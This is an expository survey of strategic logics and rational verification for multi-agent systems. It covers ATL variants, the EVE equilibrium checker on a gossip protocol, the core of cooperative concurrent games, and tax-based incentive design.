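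The usual form of repeated elimination in game theory also allows for such probabilities. *Who Observes Whom* (2026) explains that each round keeps the actions that are a best response to some belief about the other agents' surviving actions. This can eliminate more actions than comparing one definite action with another.

### How much knowledge a prediction needs

In the small game above, A only has to be rational, while B has to be rational and know that A is rational. Longer chains of elimination need more assumptions of this kind. An example is the earlier game in which two agents each choose a quality level from 0 to 7 for a joint service. Each agent gets the lower of the two levels, plus 4 if its own choice was lower or 2 if they tied.

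Level 7 is never a best response. If an agent thinks the other might choose 6 or 7, it does better with 6. Otherwise, it does better with the highest level it thinks the other might choose, because this adds the bonus for a tie and loses nothing in the other cases. The best response to any level above 0 is one level lower, so every level except 7 is the best response to some choice, and only level 7 drops out in the first round. Level 6 then drops out for the same reason, and so on, until only level 0 is left after seven rounds.

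Predicting in this way that the service will be worthless requires both agents to be rational, with knowledge of their rationality nested six deep. If each agent knows only that the other is rational, just two rounds of elimination are justified, and any level from 0 to 5 remains possible. R-ATL's definition of dominance eliminates no level. Level 6 ties with level 7 whenever the other agent chooses 5 or less, and no other level beats 7 in every case.

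Common knowledge of rationality covers games of every length, because it justifies any number of rounds. Common belief is enough if mistakes are allowed. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) attributes to Arieli a theorem that agents who are rational and commonly believe that everyone is rational can choose exactly the actions that survive repeated elimination of actions that are not a best response. The theorem covers a wide class of games, including many with infinitely many strategies, if payoffs are bounded and vary continuously. The 2025 paper extends it to less regular payoffs, although its most general result needs an additional axiom of set theory.

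Even so, common knowledge of rationality is a lot to assume about agents from different companies. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) derives the same predictions for two-player games from a condition on the method that selects the agents' actions. The condition, called inheritance, is that the method must still select the same actions, possibly along with others, after we delete actions it didn't select.

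In the game with Up and Down, a method that never selects dominated actions can't select Down. Deleting Down makes Right dominated, so the method can't select Right in the smaller game. By inheritance, it can't select Right in the original game either. This argument doesn't rely on what B knows about A. It might suit a marketplace that recommends actions to both sides, since the designer could check the method for inheritance. But someone would still have to make sure the agents follow the recommendations.

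### Reasoning about commitments

R-ATL can express that a coalition has a rational strategy, but its formulas can't name the strategy. *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge, 2005) introduced counterfactual ATL (CATL), whose formulas can name strategies. The formula C_b(s, φ) means that φ would hold if agent b committed to strategy s. We evaluate it by deleting every transition in which b departs from s and checking whether φ holds in the remaining model.

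Let "yield" be B's strategy of skipping while A is waiting and moving once A has crossed. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ eventually "A has crossed" is false at the start, but C_B(yield, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ eventually "A has crossed") is true. A designer can use the second formula to check that a rule giving A the right of way would let A cross if B obeys it.

CATL treats commitments as irrevocable. It models B's promise to yield by deleting the transitions in which B breaks it, so it can't express that B has promised to yield but could still drive on. A designer who doubts that B will keep its promise has to include the reasons for keeping it, such as a fine, in the states and payoffs.

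Van der Hoek and colleagues represent preferences with payoff facts such as "agent 1 gets at least 3". CATL can do more with these facts than plain ATL because it lets us consider the other agents' strategies one at a time. This matters for defining a dominant strategy, which is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do.

A strategy is dominant for an agent if, under each commitment the other agent could make, it guarantees whatever payoff the agent can guarantee under that commitment. Van der Hoek and colleagues use a game to show why the condition must be applied to each commitment separately. Two people each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. The first prefers Bach and the second Stravinsky, but each gets 0 if they go to different concerts. Neither can guarantee more than 0, and either choice guarantees that much. If the condition were applied without fixing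 the other person's commitment, Bach would therefore count as a dominant strategy for the first person, who would do better at the Stravinsky concert if the other went there.

CATL can also express that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium or that its outcome is Pareto optimal. The equilibrium formula is true if, were agent 2 to commit to its strategy from the pair, agent 1 could get every payoff it can achieve by using its own strategy from the pair. The same must hold with the roles reversed.

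In CATL, a strategy is dominated if another never does worse and sometimes does better, which is a broader definition than R-ATL's. In an example about loading a rocket, an agent that does nothing gets 0, 7 or 1, depending on what another agent does. If it unloads, it gets 0, 0 or 1 in the same three cases. Unloading is therefore dominated in CATL but not in R-ATL. It is also part of a Nash equilibrium, in which the other agent fuels the rocket and both choices give 1. Anyone who requires agents to avoid dominated strategies therefore has to specify which definition applies.

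Checking a CATL formula takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. But CATL cannot express "for every strategy", so a formula about dominance has to list the strategies one by one. This list is short in a game with a single move, but in a longer game it can make the formula too long to write down.

B's decision to yield affects A's welfare as well as A's abilities. *Reasoning about Welfare-Affecting Capabilities in Concurrent Games* (Li and Lorini, 2026) adds operators for the benefit and harm that one coalition can bring to another through its strategic choices. A coalition that can benefit another is a potential benefactor. Designers can use these operators to ask who depends on whose goodwill, which a formula about A's own abilities doesn't show.

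### Preferences over states and over whole courses of events

Kurzen (2007), in *Logics for Cooperation, Actions and Preferences*, argues that a logic of cooperation should cover what a group can achieve, how it can do so, and why its members would want to. Her models label each transition with the actions that bring it about, and specify which actions each agent can perform and how each agent ranks the states. A formula can then express that a group can make the next transition an improvement for a particular agent. Kurzen (2009), in *Reasoning about cooperation, actions and preferences*, gives a complete axiomatization of the logic and shows that satisfiability is decidable but EXPTIME-hard.

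Her logic can express a kind of stability. A state is stable if no coalition can move the system to a state that all its members strictly prefer. The start of the crossing is stable. Neither vehicle alone can ensure that it gets across. Together they can get one vehicle across in the next round, but the other is still waiting and is no better off. Both could be across in two rounds, but the definition compares only the current state with the next one, so it counts two vehicles that wait forever as stable, although both would prefer to take turns. Ranking whole courses of events, as Li and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

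Even for preferences over states, the right model depends on how agents bring about changes. *Cooperation and Stability in Modal Logics* (Dégremont and Kurzen, 2010) compares three kinds of model. The simplest has an arrow from one state to another for each coalition that can make that change. This works well for trades, where the traders alone determine who ends up with what. The crossing instead needs a model that derives a coalition's power from its members' actions, because where A ends up when it moves depends on what B does in the same round. The choice of model also affects which kind of stability takes a more powerful language to define. In some models it is the kind where all members of a coalition must strictly gain, and in others the kind where they must only be no worse off.

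*On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* (Guelev, 2026) adds preferences over whole courses of events to a stronger version of ATL. In plain ATL, each new ability operator lets all agents choose new strategies. With strategy contexts, the strategies chosen by an outer operator stay in force, so a formula can describe what happens when one agent changes its strategy while the others keep theirs. Researchers had already used this to express that an equilibrium achieves a given set of goals, but their formulas didn't mention which other outcomes the agents would have preferred. Guelev adds an operator to express that an agent ranks the courses of events satisfying one condition below those satisfying another, a form of lifted preference.

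Guelev also expresses secure equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by deviating alone or harm another agent by doing so. The crossing has Nash equilibria, such as the one in which A moves at once and B yields, but no secure equilibrium. Whenever one vehicle is due to cross first, the other could drive into its path. If neither ever crosses, either could gain by moving. If both move and crash, either could gain by letting the other go first. Each vehicle therefore has a reason to keep to an agreement on who goes first, but the agreement doesn't protect it from a faulty or malicious partner.

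Formulas with Guelev's preference operator can be translated into formulas without it if each agent's ranking divides the possible courses of events into finitely many groups, the agent has no preference within a group, and a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) describes each group. LTL describes a single course of events with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Vehicle A's ranking has three groups: A eventually crosses, A neither crosses nor crashes, and A crashes. If A also cared how soon it crossed, there would be a separate group for each round in which it could cross, so there would be infinitely many groups and the translation would not apply.

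Payoffs averaged over an endless run can also take infinitely many values. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) handles them by requiring a single strategy to achieve both a temporal goal and a minimum average payoff. Suppose a delivery vehicle earns 2 in each round it uses the bus lane and 1 in each round it doesn't. It can ensure that it never uses the bus lane, and it can ensure an average of 2, but no strategy does both. Two separate ability formulas would both be true, so they would not show that the goals conflict.

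Model checking for this logic is 2EXPTIME-complete when each guarantee concerns a single payoff, so in the worst case the running time grows as an exponential of an exponential. This is no worse than for ATL\*, the extension of ATL in which temporal operators can be combined freely, and most of the complexity comes from the temporal goals. The logic's main limitation is that a formula can state that a coalition is able to raise its members' average payoffs above a fixed number, such as 5, but not above what they get under everyone's current strategies.

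## A gossip protocol: what self-interested agents will do

Many online services keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each server answers clients from its own copy, and the servers periodically exchange short "gossip" messages to update their copies. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) models this as a game in which every server has its own goal. The paper uses the game to test EVE, the Equilibrium Verification Environment, a program that works out which properties a system will have if its agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Assuming a Nash equilibrium is stronger than assuming only that agents avoid dominated strategies, which was not enough to rule out a crash between two vehicles at a crossing.

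In the model, each server is either serving clients or in gossip mode. A server that is serving chooses in every round whether to continue or switch to gossip mode. Once in gossip mode, it waits until at least one other server is in gossip mode too. They exchange updates and return to serving in the next round. With two servers, the system can move between four states:

| Current state | Possible next states |
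|---|---|
| Both serving | any of the four |
| Only server 1 in gossip mode | the same state, or both in gossip mode |
| Only server 2 in gossip mode | the same state, or both in gossip mode |
| Both in gossip mode | both serving |

Each server's goal is the LTL formula "always eventually, this server is in gossip mode". It requires that, at every point in time, the server is in gossip mode then or later, which means that the server is in gossip mode infinitely often. A server prefers every run (a complete, endless course of events) that satisfies its goal to every run that doesn't, and has no other preferences.

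### Three questions about equilibria

Once every agent has chosen a strategy, the system follows a single run. For a property φ of runs, rational verification asks three questions:

- Does the system have an equilibrium?
- Does φ hold in some equilibrium?
- Does φ hold in every equilibrium?

The answer to the last question is automatically yes if there are no equilibria. Suppose two agents each name 0 or 1, and agent 1 wants the numbers to match while agent 2 wants them to differ. Whatever they name, one of them would gain by switching numbers, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. Every property then holds "in every equilibrium", including contradictory ones. A designer who gets a yes should also check that an equilibrium exists.

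Suppose the designer of the two-server system wants the servers to exchange updates infinitely often. In LTL, this is "always eventually (both servers are in gossip mode)". The property fails in the run where both servers serve forever, so the system would fail ordinary model checking. Neither server can ensure the property alone, because the other might never stop serving.

The property still holds in every equilibrium. A server can reach its goal without help by switching to gossip mode whenever it is serving. It then either waits there forever, or meets the other server, returns to serving and switches again. A server that was missing its goal would gain by adopting this strategy, so both servers reach their goals in every equilibrium. When one server enters gossip mode, it stays there until the other joins it, which must happen eventually because the other is also in gossip mode infinitely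 often.

This result depends on exactly how the goals are defined. Gutierrez and colleagues write that the servers will seek runs in which each gossips with at least one other server infinitely often, but their formula also counts a server as successful if it waits alone in gossip mode forever. If each server's goal were instead to exchange updates infinitely often, both servers serving forever would be an equilibrium, because a server that switched to gossip mode alone would have no partner to exchange updates with. The designer's property would still hold in some equilibria, such as the one where both servers keep switching together, but not in all of them.

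Gutierrez and colleagues used EVE to check two other properties. They found that no equilibrium keeps all the servers in gossip mode forever, and that in every equilibrium at least one server serves clients infinitely often. Both results hold for every run, in equilibrium or not, because the rules return all the servers to serving in the round after they are all in gossip mode. Ordinary model checking could therefore have established them. The experiment is a test of EVE's speed, as its designers present it, and not evidence that these properties required equilibrium analysis.

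### How EVE finds an equilibrium

An agent has reason to deviate only if it misses its goal and deviating would help. So a run can be an equilibrium only if, whenever an agent that misses its goal deviates, the others can respond by keeping it from that goal. Their response is called a punishment strategy. EVE uses this idea to search for equilibria.

1. **Translate the goals.** For each goal, EVE builds an automaton, a simple machine that reads the run and tracks progress towards the goal. It combines these automata with the model. Each state of the combined model has a number for each agent, and an agent reaches its goal if the lowest of its numbers that appears infinitely often is even. Success now depends only on what keeps happening, so a punishment works however late it starts.
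2. **Guess who succeeds.** EVE picks a set of agents and assumes that they reach their goals. With n agents there are 2ⁿ sets to try.
3. **Find where the others can be punished.** For each remaining agent, EVE computes the punishment region, which contains every state from which all the other agents together can keep this agent from its goal, whatever it does. This is a contest between two sides, known as a parity game, and EVE passes it to an existing solver.
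4. **Delete what would let them escape.** EVE deletes every state that lies outside the punishment region of one of these agents. It also deletes every combination of moves from which one of them could leave its region by changing only its own move.
5. **Search for a run.** EVE looks in what is left for a run in which all the agents from step 2 reach their goals.

If EVE finds such a run, it has found an equilibrium. Every agent follows the run, and if an agent that doesn't achieve its goal on the run deviates, the others switch to punishing that agent. If no guess produces such a run, the system has no equilibrium.

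To check whether φ holds in some equilibrium, EVE also requires φ in step 5. To check whether φ holds in every equilibrium, it searches for one where φ is false. If it finds one, it outputs the agents' strategies as a counterexample.

Suppose EVE runs on the original gossip goals with the guess that only server 1 succeeds. Server 2 can always reach its goal alone, so its punishment region is empty and step 4 deletes the whole model. A run remains only under the guess that both servers succeed.

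The result is different if the servers' goal is to exchange updates. Each server can punish the other from any state by serving forever from its next opportunity, so step 4 deletes nothing when EVE guesses that neither server succeeds. Step 5 then has no goals to satisfy and accepts any run, including the one in which both servers serve forever.

### Running times and worst-case cost

Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with PRALINE, a tool for computing Nash equilibria, and MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. They used a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory and stopped any check still running after two hours. The table gives the time in seconds to check whether an equilibrium exists and whether a property holds in every equilibrium.

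| Servers | EVE: exists | EVE: every | PRALINE: exists | PRALINE: every | MCMAS: exists | MCMAS: every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 1.41 | 0.76 | 548.82 | 760.65 | 3,272.57 |
| 6 | 16.63 | 336.42 | 255.02 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |
| 8 | 4,697.49 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

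The "exists" columns give the fairer comparison, because PRALINE and MCMAS have no direct way to check a property in some or every equilibrium. To make them do so, Gutierrez and colleagues added two agents who play the number-matching game. Both agents also succeed whenever φ holds. If φ fails, one of them always wants to switch its choice. The larger system therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one in which φ holds. But the extra agents greatly enlarge the models that PRALINE and MCMAS have to check.

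EVE is the fastest of the three on the larger systems, but it took 78 minutes to check whether eight servers have an equilibrium. That model has 256 states and 6,561 transitions, which is small compared with most software. EVE was faster on a protocol in which agents vote on each other's requests to update data. With eight agents, this model has nine states and 1,280 transitions, and EVE took less than 13 minutes on each of the three questions.

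In the worst case, all three questions are 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals, even if the model lists every state. Most of this difficulty comes from the goals, because the automaton for a goal can be doubly exponential in the goal's length. The running time grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of agents, because step 2 has 2ⁿ possible guesses.

Checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium is much easier than reasoning about every equilibrium. Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues report in *Rational Verification* that this check is PSPACE-complete for LTL goals. A designer who has already written a protocol can use the check to find out whether any agent would gain by departing from it.

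Simpler goals also reduce the computation needed. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) studies goals written in a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) formula means that if each condition on one list holds infinitely often, then so does each condition on another. For example, a server's goal might be to keep answering requests if clients keep sending them. The first list can be empty, so the original gossip goals are GR(1) formulas too.

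For a GR(1) goal, a checker can add two counters to the model instead of using a large automaton. Each counter records the next condition to be met in one of the goal's two lists. If the lists have m and n conditions, the model becomes only (m + 1)(n + 1) times larger, and the checker can compute an agent's punishment region in polynomial time. The table shows the computational complexity of checking whether φ holds in some equilibrium when the model lists every state.

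| Agents' goals | Property φ | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | polynomial time for a fixed number of agents |
| Highest average payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| Highest average payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

When agents want to maximize their average payoff, the checker replaces the punishment region with a number, the highest average an agent can guarantee itself from a given state when all the others work against it. A run can be an equilibrium if it gives each agent at least as much as that agent could guarantee itself after any deviation.

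Some goals that are not GR(1) formulas can be rewritten as GR(1) formulas. "Vehicle A eventually crosses" can be written as "A is across infinitely often", because a vehicle that has crossed stays across. Similarly, a crash at the crossing is permanent, so "there is never a crash" is equivalent to "infinitely often, there is no crash". To express that one event comes before another, the designer may have to add facts to the model that record what has already happened, which makes the model larger.

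These methods also run quickly only if the model is small when written out in full, since even a polynomial-time method has to process every state.

### Stating equilibria in Strategy Logic

EVE has the definition of equilibrium built into its algorithm. Strategy Logic instead lets the user write the definition as a formula. Unlike CATL, the logic of commitments, it has variables for strategies and can express both "there is a strategy x", written ⟨⟨x⟩⟩, and "for every strategy y", written y. The notation (1, x) means that agent 1 uses x. Abate and colleagues give a formula stating that an equilibrium exists. For two agents with goals γ₁ and γ₂, it is:

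⟨⟨x₁⟩⟩ (1, x₁) ⟨⟨x₂⟩⟩ (2, x₂) [(not-γ₁ → y₁ (1, y₁) not-γ₁) and (not-γ₂ → y₂ (2, y₂) not-γ₂)]

The formula means that the agents have strategies x₁ and x₂ such that, if agent 1 misses its goal when they use them, it would also miss it with any other strategy y₁ while agent 2 keeps using x₂. The same is true of agent 2 with the roles reversed. Adding "and φ" inside the square brackets gives a formula for "φ holds in some equilibrium".

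With this approach, a designer who wants a different standard of rationality can change the formula and keep the same model checker. However, the checker has to handle every combination of "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy" that a user might write. MCMAS considers only memoryless strategies. Abate and colleagues explain that this avoids the undecidability that arises when agents have perfect recall but see only part of the state.

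This restriction can change the answer. In one of the tests by Gutierrez and colleagues, EVE and PRALINE both found an equilibrium in a game with 12 states, but MCMAS reported none because the equilibrium required agents with memory. A negative result from MCMAS therefore means only that there is no equilibrium in memoryless strategies.

### When equivalent models have different equilibria

Engineers often simplify a model before they check it, for example by merging states that behave the same way. Two models are bisimilar if we can pair up their states, including their starting states, so that paired states have the same basic facts and the same combination of actions always leads from one pair to another. Bisimilar models satisfy the same temporal formulas, so ordinary model checking gives the same answer for both. We would also expect them to have the same equilibria, since otherwise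 simplifying the model or replacing a component with an equivalent one could change the prediction without changing the system's possible behaviour.

But bisimilar models can have different equilibria if agents see only the sequence of states. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are both missing their goals, and agent 3 can block either of them after a deviation, but not both. In one model, a deviation by agent 1 leads to state t1 and a deviation by agent 2 leads to state t2. The two states have the same facts and possible futures, but agent 3 can tell from the state which agent to block, so neither gains by deviating. If an engineer merges t1 and t2, agent 3 no longer knows whom to block. Whichever agent it chooses, the other can gain by deviating, so the equilibrium disappears.

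EVE avoids this problem by letting strategies depend on the agents' past actions as well as on the states. Agent 3 then knows who deviated in both models. Gutierrez and colleagues tested all three tools on a pair of bisimilar games with three agents, and on larger versions of them. EVE found an equilibrium in both games. PRALINE and MCMAS, whose strategies depend only on states, found an equilibrium in only one. In the largest version, with about 50 states, EVE and PRALINE took similar amounts of time and still gave different answers about whether the second game had an equilibrium.

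Whether EVE gives the better answer depends on what the real agents can observe. If every agent can read a shared log of actions, the equilibrium disappears only because the simpler model merges states. If agents come from different companies and see only the results of each other's actions, they may be unable to tell whom to punish, and so could not maintain the equilibrium that EVE finds. Modelling such agents accurately is difficult, because checking whether an equilibrium exists is undecidable for more than two agents with incomplete information.

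### Agents that play different equilibria, or none

All these results assume that the agents play an equilibrium, and a system may have many. A designer who checks that a property holds in every equilibrium doesn't seem to need to know which one the agents will choose.

The two vehicles at the crossing show why this is not enough. Both cross safely in every equilibrium, because if a run ended in a crash, either vehicle would do better by skipping that round and crossing later, and if a vehicle never moved, it would do better by moving when the other skips. But in one equilibrium A moves first and B yields, and in another the order is reversed. If A follows its strategy from the first and B follows its strategy from the second, both move at once and crash. Checking every equilibrium is therefore enough only if all the agents choose the same one.

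The gossip system with the original goals is safer because each server has a strategy that guarantees its goal whatever the other does. If both servers use such strategies, they will exchange updates infinitely often, even if neither knows anything about the other's strategy. A designer can test for this kind of safety by checking that every agent can guarantee its own goal and that φ holds in every run where all the goals are met. The crossing fails this test because neither vehicle can guarantee that it will cross.

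If φ holds in some equilibria but not in others, the designer can recommend a good one. EVE helps by producing a strategy for each agent. Gutierrez and colleagues illustrate this with two robots that start in opposite corners of a grid with obstacles. Each must move every round and wants to reach the diagonally opposite corner. In one layout, only one robot has somewhere to wait while the other passes, and no equilibrium gets both to their corners without a collision. In another, both do, and a safe equilibrium exists. On seven-by-seven grids, EVE took 49 seconds on average to check for an equilibrium without collisions. Neither robot gains by departing alone from the recommended strategy if it expects the other to follow it, although agents in other systems might gain by departing together.

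A recommended equilibrium can still depend on a threat that the agent making it would not want to carry out. Suppose server 1 wants to exchange updates infinitely often, while server 2 only wants to be in gossip mode infinitely often. In one equilibrium, server 2 waits in gossip mode forever and server 1 never joins it. If server 1 did join, server 2's strategy would be to serve forever afterwards, so server 1 gains nothing by joining. But carrying out this threat would prevent server 2 from achieving its own goal, so server 1 has good reason not to believe it. A stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium, rules out this pair of strategies because it requires the agents' strategies to remain an equilibrium after every possible history. Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that there are stricter standards and treat Nash equilibrium as a starting point.

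Some agents won't play any equilibrium, because they are faulty, are still learning or have goals different from the ones the modeller assumed. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens with language-model agents. When a failure would be serious, the designer should also check what each agent can guarantee without relying on the others' rationality. For example, at the crossing, A can avoid a crash even if B's software is broken, though it may have to wait forever.

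## Sharing a resource: agreements and incentives that make cooperation stable

Two companies' programs send files over the same data link. Each can share the link, by using at most half of its capacity, or grab as much as it can get. If both grab, their traffic jams the link. The payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 shares | Agent 2 grabs |
|---|---|---|
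| Agent 1 shares | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 grabs | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Grabbing the link corresponds to defecting, so mutual grabbing is the only Nash equilibrium. Equilibrium checking can therefore only confirm that self-interested agents will jam the link. To get a better result, the designer has to either change the payoffs or let the agents make binding agreements.

### Agreements that no coalition can improve on

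A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by a single agent while the others keep their strategies fixed. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) instead studies the core, which is the set of outcomes from which no coalition has a beneficial joint deviation. What a coalition gains by deviating depends on how the other agents react, so the definition must also specify which reactions to consider. In the main version, a deviation counts as beneficial only if it makes every member of the coalition better off whatever the other agents do.

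If the two programs choose once, only mutual sharing passes this test:

- **Both grab (1, 1).** Together, the agents can switch to sharing and get 3 each, so this outcome is not in the core.
- **One grabs (4, 0).** The agent that shares gets 0. By grabbing, it would get at least 1 whatever the other did, so this outcome is not in the core either.
- **Both share (3, 3).** No outcome gives both agents more than 3. An agent that grabs alone gets 4 if the other keeps sharing but only 1 if the other responds by grabbing, so it can't be sure of gaining. This outcome is in the core.

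The core can also contain very unequal agreements. Suppose the agents use the link forever and care about their average payoffs. Agent 2 always shares, and agent 1 grabs in two of every three rounds. Agent 1 then averages about 3.67 and agent 2 averages 1. Agent 2 can't guarantee itself more than 1 by acting alone, and no joint plan is better for both, so this agreement is in the core.

An earlier paper, *Reasoning about coalitional games* (2009) by Thomas Ågotnes, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge, develops two logics for coalitional games whose formulas can express that an outcome is in the core. Its models are simpler and specify directly which outcomes each coalition can choose and how each agent ranks them. They work well when a coalition's choice settles what its members get, but they don't suit the data link, where what agent 1 gets by grabbing depends on what agent 2 does.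 A concurrent game represents this dependence because it derives outcomes from everyone's actions.

### Why the core is never empty for temporal goals

Gutierrez and colleagues mainly study agents that care only about achieving their LTL goals, as the gossip servers do. A coalition of such agents has a beneficial deviation if none of its members is achieving its goal and they have a joint strategy that guarantees all their goals whatever the others do.

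Suppose two gossip servers each have the goal of exchanging updates infinitely often. It is an equilibrium for both to serve clients forever, but this outcome is not in the core, because both servers can reach their goals by switching to gossip mode together. In every core outcome, they exchange updates infinitely often.

A game with LTL goals always has at least one core outcome. If an outcome is not in the core, some coalition has a joint strategy that guarantees its members' goals. Once that coalition adopts the strategy and keeps it, its members reach their goals whatever the other agents do. If the new outcome is not in the core either, another coalition has a beneficial deviation. This coalition includes no one from the first, since those agents have already reached their goals. It also adopts its strategy and keeps it. The set of agents with guaranteed goals grows at every step, so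 the process must stop, and it can only stop at an outcome in the core.

The argument assumes that agents want nothing more once they have reached their goals. With numerical payoffs, another coalition can offer an agent more than it already has. The core is still never empty for two agents, but it can be empty for three. In an example from Gutierrez and colleagues, three agents make a permanent choice between outcomes that we can call red, blue and yellow.

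| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Who can force something better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 1 | 0 | Agents 2 and 3 can force blue |
| Blue | 0 | 2 | 1 | Agents 1 and 3 can force yellow |
| Yellow | 1 | 0 | 2 | Agents 1 and 2 can force red |

If they never choose, each gets −1, and all three would prefer any colour. Every agreement therefore gives some coalition a reason to break it, so the core is empty. A designer who checks whether a property holds "in every core outcome" of such a game will always get a yes, just as they would if they checked "every equilibrium" of a game that has none.

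### Testing membership with ATL\*

The definition of the core compares what happens with what coalitions can guarantee, and ATL\* can express both. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a property φ holds in some core outcome of a game with two agents, whose goals are γ₁ and γ₂. One way for this to happen is that agent 1 reaches its goal and agent 2 misses its own. The formula for this case is:

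⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ (φ and γ₁ and not-γ₂) and not ⟨⟨2⟩⟩ γ₂

The first part means that some run satisfies φ and agent 1's goal but not agent 2's. The second part means that agent 2 cannot guarantee its goal. When both agents miss their goals, the formula also has to rule out a deviation by agent 1 and a joint deviation by the pair. The full formula joins the cases with "or", one for each set of successful agents.

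Whether given strategies are in the core depends only on which agents meet their goals in the run the strategies produce. A checker follows this run to find the agents that miss their goals, then tests whether any group of them could guarantee all its members' goals. If no group could, the strategies are in the core.

With two or more agents, checking whether a property holds in some or every core outcome is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same worst-case complexity as for Nash equilibria with LTL goals. Checking whether given strategies are in the core is also 2EXPTIME-complete, although checking whether they form a Nash equilibrium is only PSPACE-complete. The core test is harder because the checker must determine what each coalition can guarantee against every response by the other agents. Checking whether a particular deviation is beneficial is PSPACE-complete.

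The ATL\* formula has a practical advantage over equilibrium checking. Merging equivalent states can make a Nash equilibrium disappear, but it can't change the answer to a question about the core, because bisimilar models satisfy the same ATL\* formulas.

### How the other agents might respond

Worst-case reasoning allows many outcomes into the core. Suppose each of the two vehicles at the crossing has the goal of eventually getting across. Vehicle A crosses at once, and B waits forever. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because B could simply move after A. But it is in the core, because B has no strategy that guarantees a crossing whatever A does. If B deviates, A might wait and then move at the same moment as B, even though A would then crash and miss its own goal.

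Gutierrez and colleagues therefore define a strong core, in which the other agents can respond to a deviation only in ways that let everyone who originally succeeded still succeed. The deviation must also work if the others don't change their strategies. B now has a beneficial deviation, which is to wait until A has crossed and then move. B then crosses whenever A does, so the outcome in which B waits forever is not in the strong core.

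The strong core is harder to analyse. Gutierrez and colleagues express it in Strategy Logic and believe that no ATL\* formula can express it for games with several agents. Their method for checking a property takes triply exponential time in the worst case. The strong core is never empty for two or three agents, but they found a four-agent game where it is empty by having a program search through small games.

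The strong core's notion of a credible response is also debatable. Gutierrez and colleagues define the strong core only for temporal goals, but we can apply the same idea to the data link. If agent 1 breaks an agreement to share, agent 2 gets 0 by continuing to share and 1 by grabbing. Both are less than the 3 it had before, so neither response would count as credible, and agent 1's deviation would succeed. Yet agent 2 does better by grabbing than by sharing once agent 1 grabs. A better test of credibility might compare a response with the other options left after the deviation, rather than with what the agent had before.

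### Charging agents that grab

The designer can also let the agents act separately but charge them a fee t for grabbing. If the other agent shares, an agent gets 4 − t by grabbing and 3 by sharing. If the other agent grabs, it gets 1 − t by grabbing and 0 by sharing. A fee above 1 makes sharing better in both cases, so sharing is a dominant strategy and mutual sharing is the only equilibrium. If the fee is exactly 1, the agents are indifferent and every outcome is an equilibrium. If it is below 1, both agents still grab.

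If the charge is effective, neither agent grabs, so neither has to pay it. A reward above 1 for sharing would produce the same behaviour, but the designer would have to pay it to both agents.

The effect of a charge for grabbing depends on when it applies. A charge on all grabbing makes every equilibrium good. Suppose the designer instead charges 2 for grabbing only when the other agent shares, reasoning that only then has someone been cheated. Mutual sharing becomes an equilibrium, since an agent that grabs alone gets 4 − 2 = 2 instead of 3. But mutual grabbing remains an equilibrium too, since neither agent is charged when both grab and an agent that shares alone gets 0. This charge therefore makes some equilibrium good, but not every one.

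### Designing incentives for temporal goals

Hyland's Oxford dissertation, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), studies how hard it is to design such charges for systems that run forever. In one of its models, each agent's first priority is to satisfy an LTL goal. If two runs both satisfy the goal, or both fail to, the agent prefers the one with the lower average cost. The designer also has an LTL goal φ, such as "the link never jams", and can add taxes to the agents' costs based on the current state and everyone's actions.

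In this model, no tax can make an agent give up its goal. If agent 1's goal is to send a file that it can send only by grabbing, it will grab no matter how high the tax is. Taxes can only affect its choice between runs that are equally good for its goal.

This limit makes it easier to check whether taxes can make φ true in some equilibrium. Taxes cannot create an equilibrium that wouldn't exist if all costs were zero, because an agent that could reach its goal by deviating would do so under any tax. The designer can recover all the equilibria of the cost-free game by taxing actions so that they all cost the same. So the designer only has to check whether one of those equilibria satisfies φ, a problem that is 2EXPTIME-complete.

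It is harder to make φ true in every equilibrium while ensuring that at least one equilibrium remains. Whether this is possible can depend on whether the taxes are static, meaning the same in every round, or dynamic, meaning that they can depend on past rounds. Suppose the designer wants the link never to jam. Under a static tax on jams, the average tax is the same for a run with one jam as for a run with none, because a single payment doesn't change the average over an endless run. A dynamic scheme can tax both agents heavily in every round after the first jam. Hyland uses a small game with this structure to prove that dynamic taxes can make some goals hold in every equilibrium when static taxes cannot.

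Even dynamic taxes can't remove a bad equilibrium if every agent reaches its goal in it and would miss that goal by deviating alone in any way that changes the run. Any other equilibrium can be removed individually, but the designer needs a single scheme that removes all the bad ones. To remove one, the scheme must make some agent prefer a different outcome. If that outcome is also bad, the scheme must make some agent prefer to leave it too. These moves can't form a cycle in which the same agent makes every move, because that agent would have to prefer an outcome to itself.

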